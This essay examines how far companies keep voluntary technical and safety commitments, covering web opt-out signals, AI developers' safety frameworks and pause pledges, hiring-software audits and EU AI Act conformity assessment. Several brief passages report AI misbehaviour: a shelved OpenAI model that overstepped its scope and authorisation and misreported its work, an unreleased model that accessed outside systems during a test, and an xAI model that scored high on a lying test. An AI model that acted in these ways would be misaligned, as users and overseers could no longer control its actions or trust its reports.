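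In March 2026, a harsher audit by webXray found that 55% of the sites it checked set advertising cookies despite an opt-out, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*. The Record reports that 194 advertising services ignored the opt-out signal and that Google's did so 86% of the time. Google, Microsoft and Meta all disputed or took issue with the findings. webXray's founder used to work on privacy at Google. The company sells its auditing tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, which gives it a reason to look for violations but doesn't make its count wrong.

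Compliance barely moved between late 2023 and early 2024, when the law was already in force and Sephora had already paid. Fines have since become more frequent. In November 2026 the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that included failing to process opt-out signals, according to *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) from CalPrivacy, as the California agency is called for short. The order also requires Hertz to test opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and mobile devices, and to review any new tracker before adding it to its sites. The clothing company Filson must stop selling or sharing data from visitors' devices until it can certify that it complies. There are no measurements yet of whether these newer penalties have changed other companies' behaviour.

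Browser makers did not use their power here as they had with certificates. Chrome, whose owner earns most of its money from advertising, added support for GPC only in 2026, after Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo. From January 2027, California will require browsers operating in the state to offer an easy way to send an opt-out signal. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) also proposed naming GPC expressly in its rules and requiring sites to honour a signal before they load trackers that sell or share data, with comments open until 20 January.

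*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the earlier signals failed because they were not enforced, and that compliance with GPC is improving steadily but slowly. The table is better evidence that the improvement is slow than that it is steady.

### Why intermediaries fixed encryption but not consent

Cloudflare and Squarespace gave their customers better encryption without asking them to learn anything. Consent platforms also serve thousands of websites each, but they did much less to bring cookie banners into line with the law, in large part because of what their customers wanted.

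A shop owner who pays a hosting company wants the site to load quickly and cause no trouble. Newer encryption helps with both and costs the owner nothing, so the company could switch it on for everyone and expect few complaints. But the same owner may not want a consent platform to add an easy reject button, because the button reduces advertising income. A platform that forced it on all its customers could lose them to a rival that left the choice open.

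Control matters too, since Cloudflare's settings take effect whatever the site's developer has done, while a consent platform relies on the developer to label every script. Customers' wishes alone might not explain the differences between the platforms. Aziz and Wilson found that Cookiebot restricted advertisers' cookies best after an opt-out, while Didomi's software did not appear to restrict them at all. OneTrust, Cookiebot and InMobi removed more of these cookies when visitors used the platform's own opt-out than when the browser sent GPC.

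Google certifies some consent platforms and also gains from the data its cookies collect. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* quotes the audit's finding that certified banners failed to stop Google's cookies after a GPC opt-out.

If this explanation is right, intermediaries will spread good practice quickly when their customers want it or don't care, and will resist when it costs customers money. A regulator can change what customers want by fining them, as California is doing. Binding the platforms directly, as Nouwens and colleagues proposed, would remove the disadvantage of being the first platform to adopt good practice.

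### Purchasers, courts and insurers

Large buyers can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale. The American government did this in 1993, when an executive order required agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, an energy-saving label then less than a year old. Manufacturers adopted the label widely, and they were unlikely to build a separate, less efficient model for other buyers. But the features were also cheap and might have spread without the order.

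Purchasing requirements work less well when the buyer can't tell whether the product complies. The US Department of Defense told contractors to meet a set of NIST security requirements for protecting sensitive information by the end of 2017, and let them vouch for their own compliance. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that the contractors it examined had not consistently met them. Since November 2025 the department has been phasing in a programme that requires some contractors to get an outside assessment. Federal buyers of accessible technology have the same problem.

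Courts can give guidance force after something has gone wrong. In negligence cases they ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful but not conclusive evidence of what that means. Following common industry practice doesn't guarantee protection either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sending boats out without working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most owners didn't supply them.

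Judges have used web accessibility guidance in discrimination cases as well. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's in 2016 because he couldn't order a pizza through its website or app with a screen reader. In 2021 a federal court ordered the company to make its website meet WCAG 2.0, although no regulation had required private businesses to follow WCAG. The case took five years and bound one company. Other companies may have acted for fear of a similar suit, but that effect is hard to separate from other influences. Companies may also respond by buying something that looks like protection, as accessiBe's customers did.

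A legal safe harbour rewards a business for following guidance before anything goes wrong. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence against some lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO's. The idea is attractive because a business that must show it followed the framework has a reason to keep records. But it might keep the records and neglect the security, as some holders of ISO 14001 certificates did with their environmental performance. There is no good evidence yet on whether laws like Ohio's reduce breaches.

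Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses, and many began asking for multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, after ransomware claims rose around 2020. They still rely heavily on what applicants tell them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy because the customer, International Control Services, had said it protected its servers with multi-factor login when it protected only its firewall that way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. An insurer that asks for more than its competitors may lose business, as a strict consent platform may.

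Comply-or-explain codes address a weakness of SHOULD, which lets an implementer ignore advice without telling anyone why. Since the early 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a corporate governance code or explain publicly why they don't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. Shareholders could have voted against the directors or sold their shares, but they seem to have accepted many of these explanations. A duty to explain at least puts departures on record, so anyone who wants to question them knows where to start.

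## How closely have AI developers followed the guidance they accepted?

AI developers have accepted safety guidance mostly through public promises, and until recently hardly anything required them to report whether they had kept those promises. Researchers have had to judge many of the promises from what the developers choose to publish. Companies listed in London, by contrast, must explain publicly when they depart from the governance code. Other rules produce evidence that anyone can look for, such as a notice on a job page or a mark in an image.

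### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, mark AI-generated images and sound, and protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

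Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

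These scores measure disclosure, because a company earned a point only if it had published evidence. A company that met a commitment without publishing evidence scored the same as one that did nothing, even though only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything.

This matters most for the protection of model weights, the lowest-scoring commitment, on which companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to potential thieves, and some signatories do little model development. Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more. That is a fair argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the 11 companies guard their weights badly.

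Other scores are generous. The average for watermarking was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no image or audio models passed automatically. Among the eight that make them, it was 83.9%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment is worded only as "protecting children", so it's hard to say what would count as breaking it.

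The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies had a reason to do that without the commitments, because it advertises their models. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited how they worked.

### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a company will find and manage severe risks from its most capable models. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will add if a model gains them.

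*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; last revised March 2026) assessed the twelve companies that had by then published a framework. Six other signatories, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, had not. This is one of the few promises an outsider can easily check, because keeping it means publishing a document.

The researchers scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

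Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

| Area of risk management | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
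| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% |

A company that copied all its peers' best practices would still score only 51%, because no company has yet fully written down the rest of what the criteria require. Perhaps nobody knows how to do those things for AI, or the criteria may be too demanding for a young industry. In governance, however, some company has already adopted most of what the criteria require, so the others could copy it without waiting for research. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

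The scores measure only what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation report that its framework had led people to expect. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Rankings also depend on the evidence considered. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at more than the frameworks.

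The law has started to give developers' safety frameworks some force, which makes precise commitments riskier for them than vague ones. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must supply one to regulators.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second document, separate from their voluntary policies, to cover their legal duties. Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group The Midas Project, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's legal document is much thinner than its voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents may simply be convenient, since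 legal definitions differ between places. But if Gallagher is right, Anthropic's most detailed promises are in the document that the law doesn't enforce.

### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct beyond the frameworks, including testing, incidents and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

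| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The experts graded companies against their own idea of adequate safety, so the grades aren't compliance rates. A company that had promised nothing could fail without breaking any commitment. The institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts share its concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own controls. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the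 framework it promised in Seoul.

The index's details are more useful than its grades. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba treated whistleblowers in ways that didn't match their policies. Meta, for instance, had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Studies of other organisations would lead us to expect this gap between policy and practice.

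OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models. It said outside testers had finished only after broad use inside the company. Reviewers criticised the timing, but the other companies' timing could be as bad or worse. Like American agencies that test more of their technology and report lower conformance, OpenAI may look worse because it disclosed more.

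### Promises to pause

Several developers had said they would stop building or releasing a model if they couldn't make it safe enough. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges. For example, OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. In it, Anthropic committed to introducing matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, and to pausing if it couldn't. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It also moved some of the stricter safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

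Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

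The main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but describes it as likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe that pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Rules that attach serious consequences to a high measurement are known to give whoever does the measuring a reason to find a low one, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

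Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay a model in some circumstances. One is when it has developed an extremely capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Both conditions look hard to meet while several companies develop similar models in secret, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether they are met. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

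The new version also requires a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases. METR, an independent evaluator, has since reviewed part of one report.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the second version of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. So Anthropic's commitment to those safeguards had always been conditional, but many people thought it was binding and the company didn't correct them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

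It seems more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise. It announced the change and published its reasons before the old policy had forced it to stop anything. That is more honest than keeping the policy and quietly ignoring it, which is largely why Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably. However, a promise to pause is only useful when pausing is against the company's interests. If a company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders should never have relied on it much, and the same applies to the promises that replaced it.

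### Disputed releases

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

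OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy (roughly, working towards a goal for a long time without supervision). It also said it had no robust way to test for that capability. Two commentators who examined the text, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

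Even if OpenAI's reading reflects what the company originally meant, it lets the company leave out the safeguards for as long as nobody can measure well the capability they depend on. A cautious rule would assume that a model has the capability until tests show otherwise. No independent body could rule on the question before the release, and OpenAI was judging a dispute in which it was a party.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a bigger risk in software that acts on its own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One score just under the limit doesn't prove that xAI aimed for it, but Gujarat's auditors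 also reported a suspicious number of readings just inside the limit there.

The evidence is weaker in a third case, where Google may well have done the evaluations its framework calls for, but nobody outside the company can check. The framework requires new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, then that it had carried out additional ones and found the update safe to launch. A week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on it all along.

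### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

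IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what work it had done. These faults matter a lot in an agent that can operate a computer, because a user who asks it to tidy one folder needs to know that it left the others alone and that its summary is true.

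This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a product, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch and had no obvious reason to invent the fault. The decision is weaker evidence that the written framework works, because Jain refers to a "bar" without saying whether the framework set it. A company also has commercial reasons not to ship an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

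OpenAI had already paused other work that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it stopped its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. It was also rewriting its framework. So OpenAI did pause, even though its written pledge to do so had become weaker. A framework can therefore understate a company's caution as well as overstate it.

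### New York City's audits of hiring software

Some rules require companies to make information public. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

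The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices about the tools from 13 (3.3%).

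The study doesn't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer has no duty to publish an audit if it doesn't use a covered tool, and the city's definition is narrow. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, and an applicant can't see how a recruiter uses a score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing report could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law never applied.

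Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may treat groups about equally, or employers with much worse results may not have published them. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, since publishing the result could invite a discrimination claim, while the penalty for a first violation is at most $500.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of enforcement. The city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring software as a test, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place.

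The 17 cases are only possible violations, because the Comptroller's auditors shared some of the uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, the difference between one and 17 can't be due to the choice of companies. The department's low count reflected how it checked for violations more than what employers were doing.

### Marks on generated images

A developer can mark an AI-generated image with a visible label or with a machine-readable mark that most viewers can't see. The machine-readable mark sits either in the pixels or in the file's metadata, which is easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't copy it.

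Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) studied watermarking under the EU AI Act in 50 widely used image generators. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and a smaller share adequately labelled deepfakes (realistic fake images of people or events). The marking figure could be somewhat higher, because some hidden watermarks can be read only with the developer's own detector.

This differs greatly from the 83.9% that makers of image and audio models scored on the White House watermarking commitment, but the two figures are compatible. Wang and colleagues scored eight large companies on what they had published, including their work on shared technical standards. The 50 generators included many smaller products, often built on another company's model, whose makers had made no commitment to the White House. A large developer can keep its commitment while people still see many unmarked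 images from other companies' products.

The AI Act's duty to mark generated content began to apply in August 2026. The 38% figure describes what companies did before European law required marking. It can serve as a baseline, but there is no comparable count yet to show whether the duty has changed what companies do.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

AI developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A site's owner can ask a crawler not to visit certain pages by naming the crawler and the pages in a text file called robots.txt. The convention dates from 1994, and the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The standard says that a crawler that has downloaded the file MUST follow its rules. It also says the rules are not a form of access control, so a crawler that ignores them can still copy the page.

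*Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt files. The researchers made the rules on their university's websites stricter in stages and tracked the behaviour of 130 self-identified bots over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with the stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. Because the researchers controlled the rules, they could compare how the same bots behaved under different ones. But the study covers only one institution, and bots can identify themselves falsely.

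TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI developers for access, reported that the share of AI bot visits that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers are alarmed, and its customers may not be typical. Its figures also suggest that most visits were to pages the bots were allowed to read, but that is little evidence of how bots behave when a site disallows them.

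Tests designed to catch violations give clearer evidence. In August 2025 Cloudflare created new websites that no search engine had listed, told all bots not to access them, and then asked the AI search company Perplexity about them. Perplexity's service answered with details from the sites. Cloudflare said Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had attributed another firm's traffic to it and that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling.

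The second part of that reply raises a real question, because the standard was written for programs that roam the web by themselves. Google also says that its tools for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt. An assistant that opens one page for one person resembles a browser, but if it answers millions of questions a day that way, the publisher may lose as many visitors as it would to a crawler. In July 2025, without waiting for agreement on this, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Unlike robots.txt, which is only a request, this stops the crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise.

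### Which promises did companies break?

An outsider can conclude that a company broke a promise only if the promise was specific, it applied to the company, and there is evidence of what the company did. Few of these cases meet all three conditions.

| Promise or rule | What outsiders can see | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework after the Seoul summit | Six signatories had published none | Broken |
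| xAI's limit of 50% on a lying test | It released a model that scored 71.9% | Broken on a plain reading, though xAI says the limit didn't apply |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | It released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly meeting them | Probably broken, but the wording is disputed |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | It removed the pledge and explained why | Withdrawn |
| Protect children, advance privacy | Partnerships and research | Vague promise kept |
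| Join a forum that shares information | All 16 companies belonged to one | Kept, with little known about what they shared |
| Secure model weights | Most companies publish nothing | Cannot be judged |
| Google's evaluation of Deep Think | A statement that it took place | Cannot be judged |
| New York City's audit law | 18 of 391 employers posted audits | Cannot be judged for most employers |
| Mark generated images | 38% of 50 generators did so adequately | A low rate, but most had made no promise |
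| Obey robots.txt | Some bots ignore it or never check it | A breach of the standard, and a broken promise only if the company had said it would obey |

The judgement on OpenAI is the most debatable. It is based on the company's admission that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, and on two outside readings of the disputed sentence, both by regular critics of AI companies. An independent panel might have agreed with OpenAI that the sentence was badly written. Even then, OpenAI wrote the sentence, and it alone decided what the sentence meant when a product was ready to ship.

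## What will conformity assessment under the EU AI Act establish?

The EU's AI Act turns some of AI developers' voluntary promises into legal requirements. Before a company can sell an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, the system must be assessed for conformity with those requirements. Companies assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves. Nobody has had to complete an assessment yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules. So there is no compliance rate to report, but the procedure is settled enough to work out what a completed assessment would establish.

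### One product from design to sale

Suppose a company wants to sell European employers a program that ranks job applicants' CVs. Under the amended Act (the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes), it would take these steps:

1. It classifies the program. CV-sorting software is one of the high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, along with exam scoring and credit scoring.
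2. It works out what the law requires. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for running all this.
3. It chooses how to comply, either by following harmonised standards or by finding its own method and justifying it.
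4. It assesses conformity through "internal control". Its own staff check the quality management system and the technical documentation, and confirm that the design process matches what the documents describe.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods) and registers the program in an EU database.
6. It monitors the program after sale, reports serious incidents, and repeats the assessment if it substantially changes the program. National authorities can demand the documents, investigate and order the program off the market.

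The CE marking on this program will therefore mean that the company has declared that the program meets the law, even if no one outside the company has tested it. The declaration still has some weight, because the company must keep the evidence behind it and can be fined for breaking the rules.

Step 1 has an exception. A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow clerical task. The exception doesn't cover the CV program, because the program profiles people. A provider that uses the exception must register the system and write down its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

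New York's audit law for hiring software has a similar weakness, since employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The European database at least lets outsiders see who has claimed the exception, but it won't cover a provider that decides its product isn't on the list.

### Who may assess their own systems

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider |
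| Biometrics, such as face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved to check conformity. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can currently require one.

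For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment the product already needs. Adding AI to a product doesn't by itself trigger an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

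In these cases a standard can take the place of an outside assessor. A company that makes face recognition software would need a notified body today because the relevant standards don't exist yet. Once they do, the company can follow them and assess itself. A vague standard would then require little of the company while also removing the need for an outside assessor, who might have required more.

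A provider that needs a notified body normally chooses it and pays its fees, as Gujarat's factories did with their pollution auditors. The 2026 amendments changed this for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body, which the provider still pays directly. This could stop providers from picking a lenient assessor. The change will rarely apply, because the Commission's role doesn't extend to AI in regulated products, which leaves mostly biometric systems.

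### What following a standard is worth

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers only the legal requirements the standard addresses, and an annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act.

In practice, the presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof. Without a standard, the CV company would have to persuade an authority that its accuracy tests were good enough. If the company could show that it had followed a standard, the authority would have to prove that the program broke the law anyway. The European Commission describes the presumption this way in its guide to AI standards, but in its reply to a complaint it wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". The guide's description is more accurate,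 because authorities can still disprove conformity.

The first standard to give this presumption under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

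CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17. That article requires written procedures for designing and testing a system, managing data and risks, monitoring the system after sale, reporting incidents, keeping records and deciding which staff are accountable. A provider that follows EN 18286 can claim the presumption of conformity with these duties, which won't apply to any high-risk system until December 2027.

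Meeting the standard doesn't show that the product itself meets Articles 9 to 15. The CV company could have an excellent procedure for checking training data and still have used unsuitable data. Nor does it show whether the company's program is accurate enough or whether a recruiter can realistically overrule it. The Commission has asked for separate standards on those questions.

### How it compares with ISO/IEC 42001

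Many companies already hold, or are considering, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI published in 2023. The standard looks similar to EN 18286, but a certificate for it doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system the Act requires.

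| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI |
| Main purpose | Meeting legal duties | Managing AI in line with the organisation's own objectives |
| Outside check | Not needed where the provider may assess itself | Needed for a certificate |
| Presumption under the AI Act | Yes, for quality management | None |
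| Minimum performance for a product | None | None |

Oddly, a company can have the presumption of conformity if it applies EN 18286 and checks its own work, but not if it only has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor.

Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set rules for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as relevant expertise among auditors, to the general rules for certifying management systems. Auditors who understand machine learning should be better at noticing when a test plan is worthless or nobody follows it. But they still audit how the organisation works, and a certifier could meet every rule in ISO/IEC 42006 without measuring how any AI product performs.

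### What a quality system reveals about behaviour

Imagine that two companies sell CV-ranking programs and both follow EN 18286. Each has a written procedure for testing whether its program ranks equally qualified men and women differently. One company withdraws any version with a gap above 2%, while the other allows gaps of up to 15%. Both can keep complete records and follow their procedures, even if one product treats women much worse than the other does.

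The legal text doesn't clearly rule this out. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, and the rules on data require providers to look for harmful bias and reduce it but don't define an acceptable gap. An authority could argue that 15% is unlawful, but it would have to base that argument on the Act or on discrimination law, because a management-system standard sets no limit. Similarly, an ISO 14001 certificate doesn't distinguish thorough firms from those that follow the standard for show.

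Regulating the process is still worthwhile because a test result applies only to the version tested, and AI products change often. A working quality system makes the company test the next version too, and its records help investigators reconstruct what went wrong after a failure. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, helped write EN 18286 and supports it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) argues for the standard on the grounds that it turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes.

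That is better than a vague promise, but an assessor verifies only that the company has a process and follows it. To learn how the CV program treats applicants, someone has to run it on a suitable set of CVs and compare the results with a limit that the company didn't choose.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

The standards that might describe such tests are late. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the Commission had cited only the quality management standard. The others, which cover areas such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, were still in development.

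CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Each draft would still go out for comment, but if the response was positive, the bodies could skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

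This saves time, but it means a first version could give companies a presumption of conformity while its drafters already know of objections they haven't addressed. Companies may also build their products around that version and resist changes to it. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and they had few good options with the law's original start date less than a year away.

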